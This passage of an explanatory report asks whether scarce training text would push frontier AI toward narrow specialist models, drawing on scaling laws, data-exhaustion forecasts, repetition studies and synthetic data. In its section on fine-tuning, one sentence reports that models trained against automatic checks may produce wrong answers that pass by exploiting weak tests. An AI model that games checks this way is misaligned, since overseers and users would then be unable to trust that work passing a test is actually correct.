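# Would data scarcity push frontier AI toward specialized models, and what would change for oversight?

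## How models are trained and what counts as specialized

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI systems of their time. Most are large language models, programs that learn from text and can answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on a computer. One such model usually serves every field, from contract law to organic chemistry. Developers have improved these general models largely by making them bigger and training them on more text. But the supply of useful public text written by people is finite, and it is forecast to run out sometime between 2026 and 2032. Data scarcity, or the "data wall", occurs when the amount of computation developers use for training grows faster than the supply of useful new training data.

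If training data becomes scarce, developers could conceivably build many narrow expert models instead of training a few models on everything. This would matter to regulators and safety testers, who now concentrate on a small number of large general models. How likely the shift is depends on how training works, and so does the meaning of "specialized", which people use for at least five different things.

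### From text to a working model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are on average a little shorter than an English word. Its behavior depends on its parameters (also called weights), which are adjustable numbers. The largest models have hundreds of billions of them or more. In pretraining, the first and longest phase, the model receives a passage and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, so a lower loss means better predictions. The model learns grammar, facts and some reasoning during pretraining because they help it predict the next token.

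Commercial developers publish few details of how they train models, but the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, releases its models' training data and intermediate versions. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the institute trained a model with 32 billion parameters. Pretraining covered 5.5 trillion tokens. The next stage used 100 billion tokens per run, chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and a third stage used another 100 billion to accustom the model to long documents. These three stages took about 47 days, and everything after them took about nine. Most of the time and nearly all of the text therefore went into pretraining, which is not aimed at any particular field.

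Most training after pretraining is fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, the examples are prompts with good answers, and the model still learns to predict the next token. In reinforcement learning, the model instead writes its own answers, each answer receives a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For some tasks, the score can come from a verifier, a procedure that checks whether an answer is right. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for this method, which replaces a learned model of human preferences with a checking function.

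A set of tasks with automatic scoring is a training environment. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the fields where such scoring is possible: mathematics, code (by running tests), formal proofs, factual questions that can be checked against a database, and games. Even in these fields, the model may find incorrect answers that pass the check, for instance by exploiting weak tests. Where no simple check exists, developers need human judgment or a substitute for it. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek uses written grading rubrics and has the model itself do the grading.

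Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, usually larger, model. It can work much better than training the smaller model directly. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), describing DeepSeek's earlier R1 model, reports that a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, while a model of the same size trained by reinforcement learning scored 47.0. Distillation can also combine specialized models into a general one. For *DeepSeek-V4*, the company first trained separate experts in areas such as mathematics, coding, agent work and instruction following. It then trained a single model to match the experts' output probabilities on text the single model had generated. A developer can therefore rely heavily on specialized models during development and still release one general model.

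### Compute, model size and data

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that go into training. A simple rule approximates it:

C ≈ 6ND

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The factor 6, as *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) explains, covers a forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, and a backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter. The forward pass costs about two operations per parameter and token, the backward pass about four. The rule holds for dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts" that use only a fraction at a time, and for them N should count the active parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, and it trained on 33 trillion tokens, which gives roughly 9.7 ×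 10^24 FLOP. (The "experts" in this name are parts of one network and have no fields of their own in the sense that matters here.)

A given amount of compute can go into a large model and little text, or into a smaller model and more text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, looked for the best split by training over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of data. They summarized the results in a formula that people now call the Chinchilla law, after the model they built to test it:

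L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss at the end of pretraining. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. A/N^a is the loss added by having too few parameters to represent the patterns in the text, and B/D^b is the loss added by having seen too little text to learn them. A, B, a and b are positive constants fitted to the training runs.

Researchers at Epoch AI later tried to reproduce this fit and found that the original optimization had stopped too early. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) gives the corrected values as E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658. With these constants, the formula gives the following results for Chinchilla, for the older and larger model Gopher, and for a hypothetical model of unlimited size trained on Chinchilla's data.

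| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| Unlimited size | no limit | 1.4 trillion | 0 | 0.075 | 1.892 |

Gopher and Chinchilla used about the same compute, yet Chinchilla has the lower loss at a quarter of the size. Hoffmann and colleagues found that Chinchilla also did better across a large range of practical tests, although the gap in loss looks small. The bottom row shows why limited data is a concern. With the text fixed at 1.4 trillion tokens, adding parameters cannot bring the loss below 1.892. Only more data, or data from which a model learns more per token, lowers that floor.

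For a given amount of training compute (C), the best ratio of text to model size is about 20 tokens (D) per parameter (N). Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the ratio stays near 20 under three different ways of counting parameters. If D = 20N, then C = 120N², so the model and its training text should both grow with the square root of compute. A hundred times the compute calls for ten times the text. Developers often train small models on far more text than this ratio suggests, because a smaller model is cheaper to run once it has many users. Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters was trained on about 1,900 tokens per parameter, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

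The formula is less reliable when data is scarce because it treats the two penalties as independent and assumes that no token is repeated. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) examined two large grids of training runs and found that the formula errs most where model size and data are far out of balance. Increasing both together lowers the loss by more than the separate terms predict. When a developer repeats text, D exceeds the amount of unique data, which counts each token once however often the model sees it. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found in experiments with repeated text that the penalty for having little unique data grows with model size. The largest model tested had only 1.4 billion parameters, so the size of the effect at the frontier is uncertain, but the result suggests that scarcity hurts the biggest models most.

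### Five things called specialized

Developers train the narrowest kind of specialized model from scratch on one field's data. *Large Language Models for History, Philosophy, and Sociology of Science* (2025) gives PubMedBERT, for biomedical text, and Galactica, for scientific text in general, as examples. Such a model can have its own vocabulary, with single tokens for technical terms that a general model breaks into pieces. But it has to learn everything, including ordinary grammar, from the field's text, and training it takes more data and compute than most users have.

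Adapted models are far more common. To make one, a developer takes an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, and trains it further on text from the field. The procedure can be the same as in training from scratch. *Pre-Training on Software Engineering Texts* (2026) compares the two and identifies the model's starting state as the only difference. Starting from a general model saves a great deal of training, since the early phase teaches things that every field needs, such as syntax. In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) adapted eight models of up to 8 billion parameters to German medicine using 9.5 billion tokens, less than a five-hundredth of Olmo 3's pretraining data. The gain in accuracy on medical questions typically reached 90% of its final size after 3.5 billion tokens.

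A developer can also make a version of its own general model for a particular field, as OpenAI has done for the life sciences with GPT-Rosalind. The method may resemble the way outsiders adapt a model, but the developer starts from its best unreleased weights and controls who uses the result.

A fourth use of the word covers products that combine a general model with retrieval. When a lawyer asks such a product a question, a search program finds relevant passages in a legal database and gives them to the model along with the question. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) points out that knowledge in a database is easy to update and to trace to a source, unlike knowledge in the model's parameters. The parameters need not change, but *Survey of Specialized Large Language Model* (2025) still counts retrieval as a method of specialization. Customers who buy a "legal AI" may be unable to tell which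 method its maker used.

Lastly, some people call a model specialized when its skills are merely uneven, though it is still one model for all purposes. The Allen Institute's 32-billion-parameter models are an example. Ettinger and colleagues report that from Olmo 2 to Olmo 3.1 Think, the score on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from 49.2 to 96.2, while the score on PopQA, a test of factual recall, fell from 37.2 to 30.9. Reinforcement learning with verifiers may well widen such gaps, since it improves performance on tasks where a program can check the answer.

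These distinctions matter for oversight because "specialized" suggests "limited", which is wrong or unproven for most of the five. Retrieval leaves the general model's abilities unchanged. Adaptation can damage them. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) measured this damage by comparing coding and mathematics models from the Qwen family with the general models from which Alibaba had made them. It counted the benchmark questions that a model answered correctly before the extra training and incorrectly afterward, with a correction for lucky guesses. The loss was low to moderate. Larger models forgot less, and the mathematics models forgot markedly more than the coding ones.

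Other training recipes cause more forgetting. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning on mathematics lowered the score of a model with 4 billion parameters by 10.7 points on a Chinese language-understanding test. *Industrial-Instruction* (2026) sensibly concludes that nobody can predict the degree of forgetting from the training method alone, so it has to be measured.

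Even when tests show that a model has lost an ability, a user may be able to recover it by prompting the model in the right way. Some of the coding models that Harmon and colleagues examined answered a question about an American president and then continued into program code, which made the answer hard to extract. Including a few worked examples in the prompt partly fixed this. Adaptation also may not remove the dangerous abilities first. It may instead weaken the training that taught the model to refuse harmful requests, and the same review of earlier work includes a study in which continued pretraining degraded alignment along with capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) has sections on cybersecurity and AI self-improvement as well as on biology and chemistry, so OpenAI evidently does not assume that a domain version is harmless outside its domain.

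### The chain of claims

The argument that data scarcity would push frontier AI toward specialized models, and thereby change oversight, is a chain of five claims:

1. Useful new text becomes scarce while training compute goes on growing.
2. The substitutes fail, or work only in some fields. They include repeated text, synthetic data (text that a model writes or rewrites) and training environments.
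3. Separate narrow models then do better than one model trained on everything.
4. Firms choose to build and sell the narrow models.
5. Oversight changes as a result.

Each of these conditions can fail while the others hold. Text might run short, but synthetic data might make up for the shortage in every field. If it did so only in mathematics and code, a general model could still outperform narrow ones in other fields through transfer, the improvement in one field that comes from training in another. Even if narrow models scored higher, firms might prefer to maintain one system because their users ask about everything. And if firms switched to domain versions that keep the general model's abilities, testers would face much the same dangers in a larger number of models.

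The Chinchilla formula casts the most doubt on the claim that narrow models are superior, at least for models trained from scratch. If a fixed stock of text is split evenly among ten models, each gets a tenth of it, and with the corrected constants the data penalty becomes 2.3 times as large. This comparison is rough, since one field's text may be easier to predict than a mixture and would then have different constants. But it means that scarcity by itself is a reason to pool data, and that the case for separate models needs other grounds, such as interference between fields or data that its owners will not share.

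The later claims can also be true without the earlier ones. Doll and colleagues give privacy, cost and local regulation as reasons for small medical models, and none of these involves a shortage of text. So a growing market in specialized models would be weak evidence that the data wall caused it.

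## When public text would run out

Most discussion of the data wall goes back to one forecast, which Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, published in 2022 and revised heavily two years later. The revised version, *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho et al., 2024), estimates the effective stock of public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens and projects that developers will be training on all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. The researchers estimated how much text exists, projected how much the largest training runs would use, and calculated when that use would equal the stock.

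### Counting the text

Villalobos and colleagues estimated the amount of text on the web by combining three figures. Google's index, their stand-in for the part of the web that search engines reach, holds about 250 billion pages. The average page in Common Crawl, a large open collection of copied web pages, contains about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes. Together, these figures give roughly 440 trillion tokens. Because they gave each input a range and simulated the combinations, their median is somewhat higher, at 510 trillion, with a 95% interval of 130 to 2,100 trillion. Most of that uncertainty comes from the number of pages, which could be between 100 billion and 1.2 trillion.

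They also estimated how much people write. Internet users uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens in 2024. Adding up the yearly totals gives about 3,100 trillion tokens for the whole web, including pages that search engines cannot see, which serves as an upper bound.

Much of this text is of little use for training. There is no standard measure of text quality, so Villalobos and colleagues relied on experiments in which other researchers filtered web text and tested the models trained on it. In one experiment, the best model was trained on only a tenth of the original text. They concluded that developers can use between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text without losing much performance.

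The next adjustment raises the number again because a developer can train on the same text several times, although each pass teaches the model less. Earlier experiments suggested that repetition could at best be worth 3 to 15 times as much data. Epoch AI lowered the upper limit to 5 because higher values would require a very wasteful number of passes. If a fifth of the text is usable and repetition triples its value, 510 trillion tokens become 306 trillion, which is close to the published figure. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion.

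On these mid-range assumptions, the 300 trillion tokens therefore come from only about 100 trillion tokens of unique data. Anyone who compares the 300 trillion figure with the unique text in a training set will overestimate how much text remains by a factor of about three.

### Projecting the demand

Villalobos and colleagues projected the size of future datasets using data on about 80 language models from 2010 to 2024. Training datasets had grown by a factor of about 2.4 per year, and the largest in 2024 typically held around 10 trillion tokens. At that rate, the largest datasets would reach 300 trillion tokens in just under four years. Villalobos and colleagues expected the stock of public text to grow much more slowly, by at most 10% a year.

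Such growth cannot continue forever because it depends on rapidly growing compute. The team therefore made a second projection from the compute that companies can probably afford, using a ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, and gave the two projections equal weight. In the median case, demand for training text reaches the supply of public text in 2028, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032.

Public text runs out sooner if developers "overtrain" their models, which means training on more than 20 tokens per parameter. According to Epoch AI, it would run out in 2027 if developers overtrained by a factor of 5 (100 tokens per parameter), and would have run out in 2025 if they had overtrained by a factor of 100. Meta overtrained Llama 3 70B by a factor of 10.

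Models could still improve after public text ran out, because developers could add parameters while keeping the text fixed. The Chinchilla formula gives an estimate of how much this would help. With 300 trillion tokens and 15 trillion parameters, the size penalty is 0.0126 and the data penalty is 0.0106, and adding parameters can remove only the size penalty. With unlimited text, an improvement equal to removing that whole penalty would take about 80 times the compute, which agrees with Epoch AI's estimate of up to two orders of magnitude. At recent rates, compute grows that much in less than three years. This is the most favorable case, since it assumes an infinitely large model and ignores the finding by Xu and colleagues that a shortage of unique data hurts larger models more.

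### What went wrong in 2022

The first version of the forecast looks much worse in hindsight. In *Will we run out of ML data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) predicted that developers would exhaust high-quality text before 2026. Their two projections had median exhaustion dates in early and mid-2024. They expected low-quality text to last until sometime between 2030 and 2050.

The forecast was roughly right about demand for data. It put the stock of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens, and the largest datasets reached that size in 2024, when Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion. But developers then exceeded the supposed limit, with DeepSeek training V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens.

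Epoch AI's 2022 forecast underestimated the supply of text. It assumed that high-quality text was an even mix of web pages and curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Later work showed that carefully filtered web text can outperform curated collections, so Epoch AI raised its estimate fivefold. The estimate rose by another factor of two to five after researchers found that models can train on the same text several times without much harm.

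This history is a reason for caution about the newer estimate, because better filtering or better use of repetition could enlarge the stock again. The 2022 team itself called its assumption that trends would continue unrealistic. Based on a poll of some of Epoch AI's staff, it estimated only about a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040.

### From compute to a date

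The 2024 forecast can be brought up to date with the rule C ≈ 6ND. If a developer uses r tokens per parameter, then N = D/r and

C ≈ 6D²/r

With D at 300 trillion, training takes about 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP at 20 tokens per parameter and about 5.4 × 10^27 at 100. (Villalobos and colleagues give 5 × 10^28 for the crossing in 2028 because their projection has the stock near 400 trillion tokens by then.)

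The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Newer models have probably passed it, but their developers do not publish the figures, so outsiders have to estimate them from the hardware. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (Nesov, 2026) estimates 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for the largest models of 2026, assuming that pretraining lasts three months and uses 40% of the chips' peak speed. According to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs. On Nesov's assumptions, 100,000 of Nvidia's two-die Blackwell chips would perform a similar number of operations, about 1.6 × 10^27.

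Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold per year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. If it keeps growing at that rate from 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in mid-2026, models would use the full stock of public text by the following dates, across Epoch AI's 90% interval.

| Effective stock | FLOP at 20 tokens per parameter | Date | FLOP at 100 tokens per parameter | Date |
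|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion | 3.0 × 10^27 | early 2027 | 6.0 × 10^26 | already passed |
| 300 trillion | 2.7 × 10^28 | mid-2028 | 5.4 × 10^27 | mid-2027 |
| 1,000 trillion | 3.0 × 10^29 | late 2029 | 6.0 × 10^28 | late 2028 |

Starting from Grok 4 instead moves each date about five months earlier. The central estimate has hardly changed since 2024, and Epoch AI does not appear to have revised it.

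The table also shows that the date depends little on the size of the stock. Ten times as much text would delay it by less than three years, because the amount of text needed to train a compute-optimal model more than doubles every year. An error as large as the one in 2022 would therefore delay the crossing but not prevent it, as long as compute keeps growing at this pace.

Compute may not keep growing fivefold. Epoch AI estimates that longer training runs have contributed about a third of the growth in compute since 2018 and that this could end around 2027. Without that contribution, growth would fall to about threefold. Developers would also need enough hardware. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP that takes ten gigawatts of power and about 3.7 million GPUs for 100 days. Meta's planned Hyperion data center should match the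 capacity of 3.7 million older H100 chips by January 2028. At the same utilization and with 8-bit arithmetic, it could perform about 1.9 × 10^28 operations in 100 days, short of the 2.7 × 10^28 in the table.

Another reason for delay is that a growing share of training compute goes to reinforcement learning instead of pretraining. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* describes how compute for reinforcement learning grew much faster than compute for pretraining. If pretraining accounts for only half of training compute, public text would run out about five months later.

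### What developers actually use

The number of tokens per parameter is a far larger uncertainty. The leading American developers were already keeping their dataset sizes secret when Epoch AI made its forecast, so Villalobos and colleagues had to leave out GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. They inferred from the models' compute that each had probably used around 13 trillion tokens. For 2025 and 2026, the useful disclosures come from developers of open-weight models. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens. That is below the historical trend, which would put the largest datasets of 2026 at nearly 60 trillion, but V4-Pro used only about a fiftieth of Grok 4's compute.

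DeepSeek's ratio of training tokens to parameters is more informative than its token total. V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on about 670 tokens for each. A run of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP at that ratio would need about 380 trillion tokens, more than the effective stock. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same run would need only 66 trillion. The best models of 2026 may therefore have used a fifth of the stock or all of it, depending on their ratio, which their developers don't disclose.

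Nesov takes a position between the two. He argues that mixture-of-experts models do best with 120 or more tokens per active parameter, which makes the best amount for a 2026 model about 160 trillion tokens. He assumes that developers have up to 200 trillion unique tokens, perhaps half of them text. On these figures the shortage begins in 2027, and by 2028 the best amount of unique data for a model would be 4.5 times what is available. The 200 trillion is a guess, and a commenter on his post objected that nobody outside the companies knows how large their collections are, since they may include large amounts of images, video and code gathered from users.

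Nesov expects developers to respond to the shortage by repeating data and making models larger. His projected 2028 model has about twice the active parameters it would have with unlimited data, and it trains on the data about twice. This is only a projection, but the model is still a general one, which shows that a developer who runs short of text has an obvious next step other than specializing.

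### Text that exists but is off limits

Epoch AI's estimate counts the text on the indexed web whether or not its owners allow AI companies to use it, and more owners are now refusing or asking for money. When the revised forecast came out, PBS's *AI gold rush for chatbot training data* (2024) described OpenAI and Google as racing to secure data. By September 2026, Lorica's *Something changed in how AI gets fed* (2026) described access to web content as "becoming more conditional". One of his examples is an academic publisher that made selected books available to AI research products for retrieval, which is different from giving permission to train on them.

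Macpherson and Tumadóttir (2026), in *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use*, describe site owners who defend themselves with blocking, licenses and lawsuits, and technology firms that sign exclusive data agreements or ignore the owners' signals. They see a measurable decrease in the openness of online information. Both work for organizations that campaign for an open internet, Public Knowledge and Creative Commons, so they have a stake in the matter. Their most important point is that research shows owners are more likely to withhold content the more valuable it is.

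If half of the usable text became unavailable to every developer, the forecast crossing would come only about ten months earlier. The effect on particular subjects could be much greater. Losing the medical journals might do a lot of harm to a model's knowledge of medicine, even though losing half of all web pages at random would do little. A single total for the whole web doesn't measure scarcity in particular subjects.

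Developers are also looking for text outside the web. Drawing on reporting by 404 Media, *AI companies are buying up old books* (Toohey, 2026) describes companies buying printed books from before 2022, in lots of 1,000 to a million, because text from that time is free of AI-generated writing. These quantities are small by the standards of pretraining, so the buyers must be paying for quality. If a book has 80,000 words, or about 100,000 tokens, a million books add 0.1 trillion tokens, a three-thousandth of the effective stock.

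Paying people to write new text would not make up the shortfall either. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Private text is more plentiful. Social media platforms and messaging apps each hold on the order of a quadrillion tokens, and using all of it would delay the shortage by about a year and a half. But much of it is low quality, training on it would gravely violate users' privacy, and it belongs to rival companies, which could gain market power from it.

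### Progress in spite of scarcity

AI progress has sped up, whereas one might expect it to have slowed if a shortage of text were already holding it back. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmark results into one score. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points per year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Non-reasoning models improved by 6 points per year. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at the top of the index in November 2026. Fable 5.2 scored 174, above the earlier trend, according to The Epoch Brief of that month.

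These results rule out the strongest version of the data wall, in which progress stops once high-quality text runs short. According to the 2022 forecast, that shortage should already have begun. The results are much weaker evidence of how much text is left, since scores would rise whether text was plentiful or developers had found other ways to improve their models despite a shortage.

Other methods probably account for much of the increase. The faster trend began with reasoning models, which developers train largely through reinforcement learning with verifiers. This training needs relatively little new human writing, and it helps most in mathematics and coding, which are among the subjects the index covers.

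Pretraining also did not put much pressure on the supply of public text for part of this period. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes a pause in the growth of pretraining runs to a shortage of chips and to the discovery of cheaper ways to turn compute into performance. Developers that were waiting for chips were not yet short of text. The larger runs of 2026 strained the supply more, but outsiders don't know how much unique data went into them, so they can't tell whether the developers had text to spare or had already begun to repeat and replace it.

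## Repeating, rewriting and generating text

A developer that runs short of new text can train on the same text again, have a model rewrite it, or have a model write something new. *Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals* (2026) reports that two large Chinese models, Kimi K2 and Qwen3, trained partly on rephrased text, and that Kimi K2's developers rephrased its knowledge corpus up to ten times. How well these methods work in different fields and for different model sizes affects whether a shortage of text would lead developers to specialize.

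### Training on the same text again

Until about 2023, most large language models went through their training text only once. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters to measure what further passes are worth. They adapted the Chinchilla law by replacing the number of training tokens with a smaller, effective number:

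D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the amount of unique data, and R is the number of repetitions, which is one less than the number of passes. R* is a constant that sets how fast repeated text loses its value. Muennighoff and colleagues estimated it at about 15, which makes each pass worth about 6% less than the one before. For 10 trillion unique tokens, the formula gives these results:

| Passes | Tokens processed | Effective tokens |
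|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 trillion | 10 trillion |
| 4 | 40 trillion | 37 trillion |
| 16 | 160 trillion | 105 trillion |
| 40 | 400 trillion | 149 trillion |
| Unlimited | no limit | 160 trillion |

Training a model four times on the same text works almost as well as training it once on four times as much text. In one experiment, a model with 8.7 billion parameters made four passes over 44 billion tokens, and its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of a model trained once on 178 billion tokens. Forty passes take ten times as much compute as four passes but yield only four times as much effective text.

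Extra passes can make a model worse, which this formula doesn't account for. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 75 million tokens and found that its loss on new text was lowest after 16 passes and then kept rising. The model had begun to overfit, meaning that it memorized its training text instead of learning patterns that also hold elsewhere. Muennighoff and colleagues saw overfitting in some of their runs too, and their formula underestimates the loss in those cases.

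Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared models trained on repeated text with otherwise identical models trained on fresh text. A second pass was worth 87% to 102% as much as fresh text, but later passes lost value faster than the 2023 formula predicts. Averaged over all repetitions, a repeated token fell to half the value of a fresh one after four or five passes when models were trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300. The 2023 formula predicts that this would take about 25 passes.

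If each repeat pass is worth half as much as the first, training on a text five times is worth as much as training once on three times as much text (1 + 4 × 0.5), and ten passes are worth 5.5 times as much. Epoch AI's estimate of the text stock already counts repetition, so ordinary repetition would not give developers additional data after the forecast date.

How text is repeated matters too. Chai and Xiong found that loss rises when a model trains on one portion of the text several times in a row, or when the repeats fall on a small number of passages. More predictable text also loses value faster when repeated. Muennighoff and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which repeating just 0.1% of the training data 100 times significantly degraded the model. A developer short of medical text, for example, probably can't make up for it by repeating a few journals a hundred times within a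 much larger dataset.

### Getting more out of each pass

The usual remedy for overfitting is regularization, which makes memorizing harder. The most common kind is weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly toward zero at each training step, so that a parameter stays large only if many examples support it. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how low the loss can go when a developer has only 200 million tokens but unlimited compute. With the usual weight decay, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even with the best number of passes over the data for its size. With a weight decay about 30 times stronger, the loss fell steadily as the models grew.

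Kim and colleagues lowered the loss further with ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained models. Every model trained on all of the text, and the models differed only in their random starting values and the order of the text. One theory is that this helps because a single model tends to learn only one of several useful features of the data, while separately trained models learn different ones.

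| Method | Lowest loss on 200 million tokens | Unique data that the usual method would need to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Usual training | 3.75 | 1 times |
| Strong weight decay | 3.43 | 2.29 times |
| Strong weight decay and ensembles | 3.17 | 5.17 times |

The last two rows are extrapolations to models of unlimited size and, for ensembles, an unlimited number of models. The best results Kim and colleagues measured were equivalent to 2.09 times the data for a single model and 3.75 times for an ensemble of five.

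Kim and colleagues found that an ensemble of three models, each with 300 million parameters, had a lower loss than the estimate for a single model of unlimited size. None of the three specialized in anything, since they all trained on the same text. Kim and colleagues also distilled an ensemble of eight into one model with 300 million parameters and kept 83% of the improvement. A developer that used this method would train many models but could still release a single general one.

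The same methods may help adapted models more. Kim and colleagues further trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on mathematical web text. An ensemble of eight such models, trained repeatedly on the same 4 billion tokens, averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for a single model trained in the standard way on 73 billion tokens. If this holds in other fields, a firm could adapt a general model with far less specialist text than standard practice requires.

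Another proposal is to change what the model predicts. Diffusion language models learn to fill in randomly hidden tokens, whereas ordinary (autoregressive) models always predict the next one. Each pass hides different tokens, so a repeated passage gives the model new predictions to make. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) found that diffusion models do better when data is limited and has to be repeated. Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison with 100 million unique tokens and 257 million parameters. Under the usual weight decay, the diffusion model had the lower loss, at 3.60 against 3.88. Under strong weight decay, the diffusion model's loss was 3.48 and the ordinary model's was 3.42, but the diffusion figure is only an upper bound, so the two were about equal. Most of the reported advantage therefore came from too little regularization in the ordinary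 models.

Xu and colleagues then applied the useful part of diffusion to ordinary models by training each one to predict the next token both from the normal text and from a copy with some tokens hidden. When added to strong weight decay, this helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique data. The improvement in loss was consistent across model sizes and also appeared on program code. The practical benefit is harder to judge, because the largest improvement, on a set of yes-or-no questions, raised accuracy from 45% to 55%, and guessing gives 50%.

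Chen and colleagues found that replacing 15% of the tokens with random ones worked better than hiding them, probably because the model has to work out from context which tokens are wrong. But their main experiments used weak weight decay, so part of the gain might disappear under the stronger setting.

### Smaller models, narrower models or neither

Xu and colleagues also proposed a replacement for the Chinchilla formula, called SoftQ, for cases where unique data is limited and compute is not:

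L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

As before, L is the loss, N the number of parameters and U the unique data, and the other letters are fitted constants. Unlike the Chinchilla formula, SoftQ lets the penalties for too few parameters and too little text interact. Extra text does little for a very small model because it lacks the capacity to absorb it, and extra parameters do little for a model with very little text. When Xu and colleagues fitted both formulas to smaller datasets and predicted the results for the largest one, SoftQ's typical error was about a fifth of Chinchilla's.

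This interaction is why scarcity hurts large models more. In SoftQ, a larger model still always has the lower loss, but scarcity reduces the gain from a larger model, so some developers may decide the extra size isn't worth the cost.

The case for smaller models is stronger if developers keep the usual training methods. Chai and Xiong used one fixed training recipe and found that, on a fixed collection of text, the best number of passes over the text fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. With half a billion unique tokens, their fitted formula predicts the lowest loss at 164 million parameters and 5.3 passes, and a higher loss if any further compute goes into either size or passes. But the best number of passes hardly changed when the amount of text grew along with the model, because it depended on the amount of unique text per parameter.

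Chai and Xiong's measurements also help with the question of narrower models. They found that the loss added by repetition depends on a single quantity,

z = (R − 1) × N/U

where R is now the number of passes. The added loss grows roughly in proportion to z, or more exactly as z^1.07. Suppose a developer divides its text by field among ten specialized models and makes the same number of passes. If each model is as large as the general model would have been, z is ten times as high and repetition adds nearly twelve times as much loss. If each is a tenth of the size, z stays the same. The developer then saves nothing on repetition, and each model has both fewer parameters and less text to learn from.

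This calculation assumes that all text is equally predictable and leaves out how training on one field can improve performance in another. Muennighoff and colleagues replaced up to half of a model's natural-language text with Python code, and its average score on 19 natural-language tasks did not fall. On two of the tasks, one of which tests reasoning, scores rose sharply once the training data included any code. So when text is scarce, a developer can fill the gap with material from another field, but not if it trains the model on one field alone.

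So the results on repeated data don't favor narrow models and, with good regularization, they don't favor small ones either. But the experiments were very small. Xu and colleagues used at most 400 million unique tokens, while DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on more than 80,000 times as much text. Kim and colleagues predict that their gains would persist with more data, but they base this on four datasets of at most 1.6 billion tokens each.

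### Model collapse

Text written by models (synthetic data) has a worse reputation than repeated text, mainly because of one experiment. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a series of models, each on the output of the one before, and the models degenerated rapidly, which researchers call model collapse. *RePro* (Yu and Xiong, 2026) cites later work that explains it by the loss of rare knowledge. Suppose one document in a million mentions a certain disease, and each document a model writes has the same chance of mentioning it. If the model writes a million documents, there is a 37% chance that none mentions the disease, in which case neither the next model nor any later one can learn about it.

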